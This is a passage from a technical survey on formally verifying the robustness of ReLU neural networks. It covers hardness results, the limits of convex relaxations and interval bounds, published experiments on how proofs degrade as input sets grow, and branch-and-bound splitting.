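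The theorem holds for input boxes of any positive radius, because the construction can be moved to any such box by rescaling the first layer's weights. It does require many unstable neurons, and in this network every ReLU is unstable over the box. Sälzer and Lange also prove a converse: if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time. A tool that can quickly show that all but ten neurons are stable has at most 1,024 linear programs to solve, even if the network is large. This is the best theoretical support for the observation that exact methods cope with large networks on small input sets. The support is indirect because the radius influences but does not determine the number of unstable neurons.

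Even an approximate answer can be hard to guarantee. Suppose the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's answer has size r₀, and a verifier proves that no such change exists within a smaller radius r. The approximation ratio is r₀/r. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, even algorithms with running time 2^{o(n^c)} cannot guarantee this ratio, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

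So for some networks, a fast verifier will certify only a small fraction of the radius at which the network is robust. But the theorem measures changes by the sum of their absolute values across all inputs, so its input sets are not boxes. It also concerns the radius a verifier can certify, not the size of an enclosure at a given radius.

Counting the inputs that violate a property is even harder than deciding whether one exists. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of the problems in NP, such as counting the assignments that make a formula true. The proof matches those assignments one to one with the violating inputs of a network. NP-completeness does not automatically imply #P-completeness, because some reductions preserve whether a solution exists but not how many there are.

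*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) responds to this with a probabilistic guarantee. Its method samples points from a candidate box and accepts the box if they all have the desired output. If ln δ / ln R samples all pass, then with confidence 1 − δ, at least a share R of the box's volume has that output. Reaching 99.9% confidence in a share of 99% takes 688 samples, regardless of the network's size or the box's width. The remaining 1% may still contain counterexamples, so this does not prove that the whole box has the desired output.

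### Relaxations that stay inexact however much time they get

A relaxation avoids the exponential number of cases, but for some networks it cannot be exact, however much computation is used. Baader and colleagues (2024) proved that the triangle relaxation, the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs (cited in Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*).

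One such network is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the box [0, 1]², its true range is [0, 1]. The ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, so the upper side of the triangle is ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. Adding x₂ gives ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. On the box [0, w]², the upper bound is 1.5w and the true maximum is w, so the tightness ratio is 1.5 at every size. The theorem is stronger than this example because it covers every ReLU network that computes the same function.

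The obvious remedy is to relax several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev study the extreme case, in which a tool handles a whole layer jointly and keeps the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex set containing every pair of input and output values. No convex method that works one layer at a time can be tighter. They show that it can still fail, with an example on the box [−1, 1]². The first layer computes

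u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, with two ReLUs for each absolute value.

The inputs of the two ReLUs add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1 on this box, so u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 when both neurons are active. When only one is active, its output can reach 2 while the other's is 0. The reachable values of (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On this set, f has a minimum of 1 at (1, 0).

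A convex set that contains the ends of both spikes must contain the point halfway between them, (1, 1). No input produces this point, and f is 0 there. Later layers cannot remove the point, because the method never relates them directly to the input. The relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of at most 0, although the true minimum is 1. This method cannot prove a true property such as "f stays above 0.5".

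### Changing the radius of the same example

The network is small, so its error is easy to work out at other radii. When r > 0.2, each spike on the box [−r, r]² ends at 2.5r − 0.5, and the convex hull is the triangle between the origin and the two ends. The upper bound on f is exact at every radius because f is largest at a corner of the hull and the corners are reachable, so all the error is in the lower bound.

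| Radius r | True minimum | Lower bound from the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relaxation is exact up to r = 0.6, although both first-layer neurons are unstable from r = 0.2 onwards. The error then grows, peaks at r = 1 and shrinks. It is zero from r = 1.5 onwards, because the box then contains the input (−1.5, 0), which the network actually maps to (1, 1).

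The enclosure never shrinks as the input set grows, but the reachable set can grow faster and close the gap between them. Over-approximation error therefore need not rise steadily with the radius, even for the tightest method of this kind. A smaller error does not help verify "f stays above 0.5" at r = 1.5, because the property is false there.

### An error as large as one likes

Mao, Zhang and Vechev generalize the example. They prove that for every input polytope X containing more than one point, and every number T, some ReLU network has a true minimum on X that exceeds this relaxation's lower bound by at least T. The same holds for upper bounds.

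Their proof first maps X onto the interval from −1 to 1 with an affine function. A ReLU layer then computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), so the reachable points form a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). The final layers compute

f = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − ½|.

The function f is never below T on the bent line. The straight line between the bent line's ends passes through (1, ½), where f is 0, so the error is at least T.

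The theorem fixes the input set X first and then chooses a network that is bad for it. Because the first step rescales X to a standard interval, the result holds for a box of radius 0.001 as well as for one of radius 1,000. The theorem therefore does not prove that relaxations break down on large input sets, since that claim is about what happens when the network is already trained and the input set is enlarged.

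The error is unbounded only in absolute terms. T multiplies the network's output, so raising T scales the true range and the error by the same factor. The true range is [T, 3T] and the enclosure is [0, 3T], so the tightness ratio is 1.5 for every T.

A separate theorem in the paper's appendix closes this gap by showing that the tightness ratio itself can be arbitrarily large. The construction again maps the input onto a bent line, then applies a function that is zero along the line and positive elsewhere in the line's convex hull. A ReLU network can approximate that function closely, so, as with the clipping network, the true output barely changes while the relaxation gives a wide range.

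Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem either, even if a method handles a fixed fraction of the layers jointly, say 90%. Mao, Zhang and Vechev separate the two halves of the bad network with layers that copy their input unchanged, adding enough of them that no jointly relaxed group includes layers from both halves. The error is then as large as before. Only a method that handles the entire network at once avoids this error, and computing the convex hull of the whole network's graph amounts to solving the original problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev also extend the results on absolute error to smooth activation functions such as the logistic sigmoid and tanh.

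### Rewriting the network or partitioning the input

The same paper gives two ways to make the joint relaxation exact. One is to rewrite the network. If the true output range is [m, n], append the function

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This clips only values outside the range from m to n, so it leaves every real output unchanged. The difference between its two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and the convex hull preserves this condition because it is linear. The final bounds are therefore exactly m and n, however loose the bounds on earlier layers are.

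With m = 0 and n = 1, c is the clipping network from the hand calculations. There the triangle relaxation treated the two neurons separately and gave a width of 5.05 at radius 5. The joint relaxation gives the exact width at every radius r, which is 2r up to r = 0.5 and 1 for larger r. As Mao, Zhang and Vechev acknowledge, using this construction to verify a network is circular, because one must know the exact bounds to append the right function. The theorem is still useful because it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that the joint relaxation bounds exactly. For relaxations that treat neurons separately, this is true only of functions with one input.

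The other remedy is to partition the input set into convex polytopes, each of which remains a convex polytope after every layer. The joint relaxation is exact on each part, so combining the bounds gives the true range. In the worst case, this approach needs no more parts than a method that treats neurons separately, which must keep splitting until every neuron is stable. For one network that computes the maximum of d inputs on [0, 1]ᵈ, the separate method needs 2^(d−1) parts (1,024 for 11 inputs), while the joint relaxation needs no partition. However, each joint bound takes far more computation, so using fewer parts may not save time.

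### What intervals can and cannot prove

Both positive and negative results have been proved for interval propagation, the method that requires the least computation. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers a classifier with one input and three training points, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. The output should be positive around 0 and negative around −2 and 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest radius at which the regions around them do not overlap is 1.

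Interval propagation provably cannot verify all three points at every radius below 1 for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. If a network's output has the right sign at all those radii, continuity forces it to be exactly 0 at −1 and at 1. Whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the range that interval propagation computes for some interval strictly between them includes that output. So for some radius below 1 around the middle point, the computed range contains 0 and verification fails. The network may still be robust, since a network with one hidden layer can classify any such set of points correctly at all these radii.

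This theorem relates error to the size of the input set only in the limit, so it does not exclude a network that intervals can verify up to radius 0.99. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a bound that also applies at much smaller radii. Their result concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. At a radius α of at most 1, no such network allows intervals to verify 2/α + 5 or more of these points (with 2/α rounded up). That is 7 points at radius 1, 9 at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1. Unlike the unbounded-error theorem, this one ties the difficulty to the radius, because a larger radius lowers the number of points at which every network in the class fails.

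Networks with more layers can have much tighter interval bounds. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier interval universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds on every box in the region, whatever its size, are within that tolerance of the function's true range.

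The clipping function gives a simple example. Written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), it has an interval enclosure of width 2r. It can also be written as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

At radius 5, x runs from −4.5 to 5.5. The inner ReLU then has the range [0, 5.5], and subtracting it from 1 gives [−4.5, 1]. The outer ReLU gives [0, 1], and the final subtraction gives [0, 1] again. Interval propagation is exact on this version at every radius. The function and the input sets are the same as before, so all of the error came from how the first network computed the function.

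Hwang and colleagues prove a version for floating-point numbers, the finite-precision numbers that computers use. For any target function rounded to such numbers, there is a network whose interval bounds equal the rounded function's exact minimum and maximum on every box within [−1, 1]ᵈ. This is stronger than the result for real numbers, where the bounds are only approximate. It does not contradict the three-point theorem, because that theorem's proof needs a continuous function that passes through zero, and floating-point numbers have gaps between them.

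None of these existence theorems helps with an already trained network. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier result that translating an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard. Training a suitable network from scratch is also difficult. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Hwang and colleagues report that the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy, compared with more than 99% for networks trained without regard to proof.

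## Measurements of networks analysed with growing input sets

The theorems allow relaxation error to be zero or very large, so it has to be measured on trained networks. The direct experiment is to keep the network fixed, enlarge the input set, and record how far the enclosure exceeds the outputs found by sampling, how many properties the tool proves, and how long it takes. The number of proofs is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a larger input set is also more likely to contain a real counterexample.

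### Handwritten digits with darkened pixels

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* reports the experiments behind the 2020 claim. Tran and colleagues trained small, medium and large convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image. The three networks had accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively. For the verification, Tran and colleagues chose 100 images that the networks classify correctly.

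They then let every pixel with a value x of at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, take any value between 0 and δx. With d = 250, this affects 15 pixels per image on average. Each of them can range from 0 to about 1.25 at δ = 0.005, and from 0 to about 3.75 at δ = 0.015. The input set is a box with nonzero width in only about 15 of its 784 dimensions, and the widest ranges cover 1.5% of the grey scale. The box does not contain the original image, because the affected pixels are almost black in every image in the box.

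The results below are for the medium network with d = 250. The polytope method is a version of DeepPoly. The ImageStar method is the approximate version, which encloses each unstable neuron in a triangle and uses linear programming to find the neuron's range.

| δ | Polytope method, proved | Polytope method, time | ImageStar, proved | ImageStar, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 86% | 214 s | 99% | 52 s |
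| 0.01 | 73% | 627 s | 99% | 257 s |
| 0.015 | 65% | 1,216 s | 99% | 749 s |

When the ranges were made three times as wide, the polytope method lost 21 of its 86 proofs. At δ = 0.015, ImageStar proved at least 34 images on which the polytope method had failed. Those images were robust, so over-approximation error caused the failures. ImageStar lost no proofs as the ranges widened, but its running time rose 14-fold because more neurons became unstable.

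Changing more pixels had a similar effect. Lowering d to 240 raised the average number of affected pixels to 25. At δ = 0.015, the polytope method then verified 38% of the images, while ImageStar verified 88% in 2,462 seconds. On the large network, the polytope method ran out of memory at δ = 0.015 for every value of d, while ImageStar verified at least 99% of the images.

On the small network with d = 250, ImageStar proved robustness for 87% of the images at all three values of δ. For most of the other 13%, blackening the pixels probably changes the network's classification, so the robustness property is false and cannot be proved. If over-approximation error were the reason for these failures, their number should have grown as the box widened.

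The comparison between methods is weaker than the comparison between box sizes, because Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival methods inside NNV. Their zonotope version verified none of the images on any of the three MNIST networks, and in one case it took 93 seconds where ImageStar took 0.74. In an appendix, they ran the original zonotope tool, ERAN-DeepZ, on a classifier of small colour photographs that classified 48 of 100 test images correctly. At the widest setting, ERAN-DeepZ verified 44 of those 48 images in 129 seconds, and ImageStar verified 46 in 468 seconds. The networks and input sets differ from the MNIST ones, so this result does not show that the rewritten version was faulty, but it does make it hard to attribute the complete failure on MNIST to zonotopes in general.

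The appendix also shows that enlarging the input set affected the two methods differently. Between the narrowest and the widest setting, the original zonotope tool completed four fewer proofs, and its time rose slightly, from 115 to 129 seconds. ImageStar completed two fewer, but its time rose from 78 to 468 seconds.

### Line segments through VGG16 and VGG19

The two VGG networks are much larger, and the input sets that Tran and colleagues used for them are much smaller. For each photograph of bell peppers, they produced a second image that the network misclassifies, using DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a small change to make a classifier fail. The input set is a short segment of the straight line between the two images. It begins at a chosen percentage of the way to the misclassified image, and its length is a fraction δ of the whole distance, where δ is either 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷.

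Such a set has only one degree of freedom, whereas the usual box lets all 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values of a VGG input vary independently.

Even so, doubling the length of the segment could make analysis much slower. On VGG19, at 50% of the way to the misclassified image, doubling the length increased the time for exact analysis from 234 to 1,770 seconds and for approximate analysis from 72 to 197. At 80% of the way, exact analysis took 67 seconds for the shorter segment and 175 for the longer one. On VGG16, both methods took about a minute at every position and for both lengths. The slowdown therefore depends on how many splits a segment forces, which its length alone does not determine. Solving linear programs at the ReLU and max-pooling layers took nearly all the time on VGG19. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small patch, and exact analysis has to split whenever more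 than one value could be the largest.

Memory is another limit. Avoiding 100 splits in VGG19's first ReLU layer, which has 3.2 million neurons, takes an estimated 2.4 GB. At that rate, the 62.8 GB of memory on the computer used in these experiments would hold about 2,600 generators. A tool that stores every generator in full would therefore run out of memory before 0.1% of the neurons in that layer were unstable.

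The VGG results are good evidence that a verifier can handle a large network if almost every neuron is stable. They provide little evidence about where the limit lies for ordinary robustness queries, because the experiment used no input sets like those in such queries.

### A network built as a difference of two monotone functions

A more recent set of measurements records the enclosure's size directly, on much smaller networks. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, also propose a network design whose enclosure is easy to compute. Its output is Φ₊(x) − Φ₋(x), where Φ₊ and Φ₋ are subnetworks that never decrease when an input increases. If l is the corner of the input box with the lowest values and u is the corner with the highest, every output lies between

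Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) and Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l).

Evaluating both subnetworks at the two corners gives the enclosure, whatever the number of layers or inputs.

To keep a subnetwork monotone, the design uses the absolute values of its weights and only activation functions that never decrease. A third of the neurons use ReLU, a third −ReLU(−z) and a third tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. With ReLU alone, a subnetwork without negative weights could only bend upwards. Interval propagation gives the same bounds on such a network, but in the published tests it took about ten times as long.

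One function can have many decompositions of this kind, and they can give different enclosures. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with the tent-shaped function 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], where the true output range is [0, 1]. Writing it as x − 2ReLU(x − 1) gives the enclosure [−2, 2]. Writing it as min(x, 1) − ReLU(x − 1) gives [−1, 1], which is half as wide but still twice the true width.

No decomposition into two monotone functions can give a narrower enclosure for this function. For a network with one input and one output, they prove that the enclosure is at least as wide as the total variation, which is the sum of all the rises and falls of the output across the input interval. Some decomposition always reaches this minimum. The tent rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its total variation is 2. For a network with several inputs, the lower bound is the largest total variation along any path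 on which no input decreases.

This determines how the method responds to a larger input set. While the function only rises or only falls, the best decomposition is exact. Once the set includes a turning point, some error is unavoidable. Most of the experiments use networks trained to fit

f(x) = sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x

on [−3, 3], which has six turning points. Over the whole interval its rises and falls add up to about 4.05, while its outputs span only about 2.07. Even the best decomposition of f would therefore have a tightness ratio of about 1.95 there.

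Below that limit, training can remove much of the over-approximation error. Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the enclosure, multiplied by a weight β, to the training loss. In three-layer networks, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average tightness ratio from 1.82 to 1.02 without measurably reducing accuracy. With β = 1, the enclosure matched the sampled outputs, but the fit was noticeably worse because a large penalty also pushes training towards functions that vary less.

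### Which network each comparison used

The published comparisons with other methods do not all use the same networks, and the most striking numbers come from the least controlled comparisons.

| What varies | Network for the new enclosure | Network for the zonotopes | Input set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification method and depth | Difference of monotone subnetworks | The same network | One input, radius 0.05 |
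| Depth and radius | Difference of monotone subnetworks | Ordinary network of about the same size | One input, several radii |
| Number of inputs | Difference of monotone subnetworks | Ordinary network of about the same size | 2 to 100 inputs, radius 0.5 |

In the fairest comparison, which is between verification methods, the enclosures from zonotopes and CROWN loosened with depth, while those from α-CROWN stayed almost exact. At eight layers, CROWN took 256 times as long as the two evaluations that the new method needs, and α-CROWN took 20,600 times as long. These figures show that extra computation can remove nearly all the error of a deep but very small network on a narrow input set. Since they are all for radius 0.05, they don't measure how α-CROWN's error would grow with the radius.

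The radius series compares the new enclosure with zonotopes passed through an ordinary network. In this series, zonotope size relative to the radius rose twelvefold at eight layers. Over the same range of radii, the new enclosure's tightness ratio fell from 1.448 to 1.219. Growth in the true output range cannot explain the zonotopes' rise. With one input, the range over a wide interval is at most the sum of the ranges over the narrow intervals that make it up, so on average it grows no faster than the radius. The zonotopes' tightness ratio must therefore have risen by a factor of roughly twelve or more.

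The same series gives the radius beyond which the new enclosure is smaller than the zonotope one. This radius had a median of 1.00 at three layers, 0.20 at four, 0.025 at six and 0.04 at eight. At two layers, the zonotopes were smaller at every radius tested. Fingerhut and colleagues caution that the results for six and eight layers overlap too much to show a further trend.

The largest ratio in the paper, 360 for zonotopes on a network with 100 inputs, is not usable evidence about input-set size. The target function depends on its first two inputs through sine terms and on the rest only through a small average, so a well-trained network should almost ignore the other 98. From 2 to 20 inputs, where the networks fitted well, the total width of the input set grew tenfold, but the zonotopes' ratio rose only from 1.65 to 1.77. It then jumped to 152 at 50 inputs and 360 at 100.

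Fingerhut and colleagues mark both configurations as poorly fitted and state that they do not use marked configurations to compare methods. The mark appears in the full results in the appendix, but not beside the figure of 360 in the main text. Sampling may inflate the ratio further, because random samples can easily miss the extreme outputs of a function with 100 inputs and so make the true range look too small.

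In the last experiment, the network predicts the next state of two connected water tanks, and each computed enclosure becomes the input set for the next step. With ordinary eight-layer networks, the median size of the zonotope enclosure passed one million after eleven steps, while the sampled set of states shrank by a factor of more than 10,000 over the whole experiment. Keeping ten times as many generators made the enclosures about ten times smaller after 20 steps, but did not change the median step at which they passed 100 times the size of the sampled set. Results varied greatly between runs, and the enclosures stayed below a size of 10 in 19 of the 60 runs.

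### The best result from one triangle per neuron

For image classifiers, the true output range is usually unknown, so researchers compare the images a verifier proves robust with the images an attack can break. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used this approach to test whether faster tools failed to prove robustness because of their shortcuts or because of the triangle relaxation itself. Salman, Yang and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, including CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes, can never give tighter bounds than the full triangle relaxation. They then computed the relaxation's exact result by solving linear programs for the lowest and highest input of every hidden neuron before bounding the output. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

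One of their networks has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with ordinary training on MNIST. They tested it at three radii, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also ran a mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour. Their results, which they give as bounds on the error rate, convert to these shares of the test images:

| Radius | Counterexample found | Proved by the triangle relaxation | Left undecided by it | Proved by the mixed-integer solver | Left undecided by it |
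|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 74% | 16% | 87% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 34% | 45% | 51% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 2% | 45% | 6% | 41% |

The counterexamples include the 2% of images that the network misclassifies without any change.

The share proved by the triangle relaxation fell from 74% to 2%, and much of the fall came from a rise in counterexamples, which are failures of the network rather than of the relaxation. Between radius 0.02 and 0.03, the proved share dropped by 39 percentage points and counterexamples rose by only 10, so most of the lost proofs became undecided cases. Between 0.03 and 0.05, the proved share dropped by another 32 points and counterexamples rose by 33, so the undecided share hardly changed.

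Excluding images with known counterexamples gives a better measure of the verifier's failures. Of the remaining images, the triangle relaxation failed to verify 18% at radius 0.02, 57% at 0.03 and 96% at 0.05. The mixed-integer solver failed on 4%, 35% and 87% at the same radii. These percentages are upper limits on the failure rates, because some undecided images may have counterexamples that nobody found.

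Comparing the two methods gives a lower limit on how often over-approximation error prevents a proof. At radius 0.02, the solver verified at least 13% of all test images on which the triangle relaxation had failed, and at 0.03 at least 17%. Over-approximation error certainly caused those failures. At 0.05 the lower limit is only 4%, but this is little evidence about the relaxation, since the solver could verify hardly any images in an hour.

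The full triangle relaxation improved on a faster method by less than its extra computation might suggest. The faster method, which chooses its linear bounds by a fixed rule, proved 65%, 24% and 1% of the images at the three radii, compared with 74%, 34% and 2% for the full relaxation. Most of the gap therefore came from the relaxation itself, and choosing better lines within the triangles could not close it.

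Verification can work beyond radius 0.05 for some networks of this size. Salman and colleagues tested a network with the same layers, trained to keep relaxed bounds tight, at radius 0.1. The solver decided every image, while the triangle relaxation left 3% undecided.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* showed a year later that a method can pass this barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time.

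The triangle relaxation bounds a neuron's output using only its summed input z, whereas the relaxation in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses the separate values being summed. Let z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle allows an output of up to 1 wherever z = 0. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the true output is 0, and a convex relaxation in terms of x₁ and x₂ can require exactly 0 there, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box. A fast algorithm based on this idea proved more than the best possible algorithm limited to the triangle.

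### Why the proved share falls even for a steady method

Every image has a true robust radius, the largest radius at which its box contains no counterexample. A verifier can prove robustness up to some smaller radius, an attack can find a counterexample from some larger radius, and the image is undecided at the radii in between.

The share of images that a verifier proves robust can fall as input sets grow even if the method does not become relatively worse. Suppose that a verifier certifies every image up to exactly half of that image's true robust radius, so its relative performance is the same for all input sizes. The share it proves at radius 0.02 then equals the share of images that are truly robust at 0.04, and its curve falls twice as fast as the true one. The undecided share starts near zero, rises, and then falls as more images have counterexamples.

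Salman and colleagues measured this gap on ten images per dataset by searching for the largest radius that each method could certify. On MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The table above gives a ratio of about 1.7, in the lower part of the MNIST range. The triangle relaxation certified 74% of the images at radius 0.02, and by linear interpolation the attacks failed on 74% at about 0.034. The true gap may be smaller, because an attack can miss the nearest counterexample.

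### Current verifiers on properties known to be true

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed 225 queries whose robustness follows from a mathematical argument or an exact calculation. They gave each of five current tools ten minutes per query. Because every property is known to be true, any missing proof is a failure of the tool.

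| Construction | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius just below the exact robust radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Differences of paired ReLUs | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Pairs in which at least one ReLU is always active | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | unsupported |
| Output constant on the whole box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | unsupported |
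| Layers that shrink every change | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

For the near-boundary queries, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact robust radius with a mixed-integer solver and tested a slightly smaller one. The tools failed to prove between 4 and 12 of the 31 queries. Exact analysis must be able to handle these networks, since the solver found their exact radii, so the difficulty came from the narrow safety margin and the time limit.

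At 0.999 times the exact radius, several tools reported a counterexample where none exists, which is worse than a timeout. The main cause was the tolerances in their arithmetic. A count of counterexamples close to the boundary can therefore include false ones unless someone runs the network on each reported input.

The paired ReLUs have the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c. The two-neuron clipping network from the hand calculations is the case b = 0, c = −1, where relaxation gave a negative lower bound although the output is never negative. The construction averages many such pairs, and the same error still causes failures in tools that combine relaxation with splitting. Each tool failed on 10 to 15 of the 46 queries.

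The constant-output networks are the opposite case. Their first layers map the entire input box to a single point, so all later layers are stable, however large they are. The four tools that support these networks each took less than six seconds on average.

Troxell and colleagues also estimated how many inputs the classification margin is sensitive to, and the effect of unstable neurons on timeouts depended on this number. When the margin was sensitive to only a few inputs, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate. A tool can split the input set along those few inputs, which is not practical when the sensitivity is spread over a thousand. This may be one reason wide input sets are easier to handle for a controller with five inputs than for an image classifier.

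### Recent sweeps over the size of the input set

Those queries vary the network as well as the radius, so they do not show how results change with radius alone. Recent measurements comparable to those from 2019, with the share of ordinary classification queries proved at a series of box radii, are hard to find, but recent work reports some of this data.

*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a sweep over radii from 0.001 to 0.4 for each combination of image and network. The researchers started with steps of 0.02, then searched in steps of 0.002 from both sides of the point where the answer changes from proved to refuted. Each query had a one-hour limit, and many timed out, particularly near that point. The timeouts are consistent with an undecided band around each image's true robust radius, so a radius that is hard to decide for one image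 can be easy to prove or refute for another.

α,β-CROWN left far fewer queries open in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), where the average timeout rate across several neighbourhood sizes was 0.5% on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. The queries there concern whether a small part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and an average over sizes can hide a steep rise at the largest one.

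The closest available measurements to a full curve of error against input-set size use the number of changed pixels as the size. The verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026) tries to prove that a classifier's output stays the same when an attacker picks a few pixels and gives them any values. It proved 99.8% of the candidate queries for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five, with a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks. Each choice of pixels gives a box that covers the full range of values for those pixels and has no width in the other dimensions. A 28-by-28 image has about 80 million choices of three pixels and 2.4 trillion choices of five, so the number of boxes grows about 30,000-fold from three pixels to five.

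The curve probably understates the decline. The largest network and the CIFAR-10 network appear only in the three-pixel results, because their bounds were already loose at that size.

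## Splitting the input set, and what tools finish in competitions

A relaxation that is too loose over a whole input set may be tight enough over each part of it. Leading verifiers use this fact through branch and bound, a loop that alternates between computing bounds and splitting. The tool keeps a list of open parts, which at first contains only the full input set, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a part from the list and compute bounds on the network's output there.
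2. If the bounds prove the property on that part, discard the part.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the bounds suggest as a counterexample. If the output breaks the property, stop, because the property is false.
4. If the output is acceptable, split the part in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the tool has proved the property on the whole input set.

The clipping network from the hand calculations, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is small enough to follow the loop on paper. At radius 1, interval propagation over the whole set could not prove that y stays below 1.5, but with branch and bound it can:

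| Part of the input set | Interval bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | split |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | proved |
| [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | split |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | proved |
| [1, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | split |
| [1, 1.25] | [0.75, 1.25] | proved |
| [1.25, 1.5] | [0.75, 1.25] | proved |

The proof takes seven bound computations and ends with four parts. The narrowest parts lie between 1 and 1.5, where the interval bounds are loosest. A uniform grid with equally narrow parts would have eight.

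Tighter bounds need fewer cuts. The triangle relaxation is exact after the first cut, at x = 0.5. The second neuron is always inactive on the left half and the first is always active on the right half, so only one neuron in each half is still unstable. Most of the error came from relaxing the two neurons together. The relaxation now gives [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which combine to the true range. Intervals still give [0, 1.5] after the same cut. The cut also makes the triangle relaxation exact at every larger radius. At radius 2, where every method failed without splitting, the relaxation now proves that y stays below 1.5.

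### Cutting the inputs or fixing the neurons

A tool can split a part by input or by neuron. Input splitting cuts the box across one input. Both halves are still boxes, and because they are narrower, the ranges of all neurons that depend on that input tend to shrink. Neuron splitting picks an unstable neuron and handles negative and positive inputs to that neuron as separate cases. This removes the relaxation error at that neuron, but the input box stays the same width unless the tool uses the new constraint to shrink it.

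In a network with one input, fixing the sign of a first-layer neuron amounts to cutting the input range at a point. With more inputs, a first-layer neuron changes sign along a flat surface that is usually tilted, and a deeper neuron changes sign along a bent one, so the resulting parts are usually not boxes.

Neuron splitting ends after a finite number of splits, because once every sign is fixed the network is a single affine map. Input splitting can go on forever if the property has no safety margin. In the clipping network, y never exceeds 1, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1 + w on any part of the input range of width w beyond x = 1, so the tool never proves y ≤ 1, however many times it splits the range.

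Whether splitting inputs or neurons takes fewer splits depends mainly on whether the network has few inputs or few unstable neurons that matter. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues. CORA splits both at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe input splitting as suited to control tasks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

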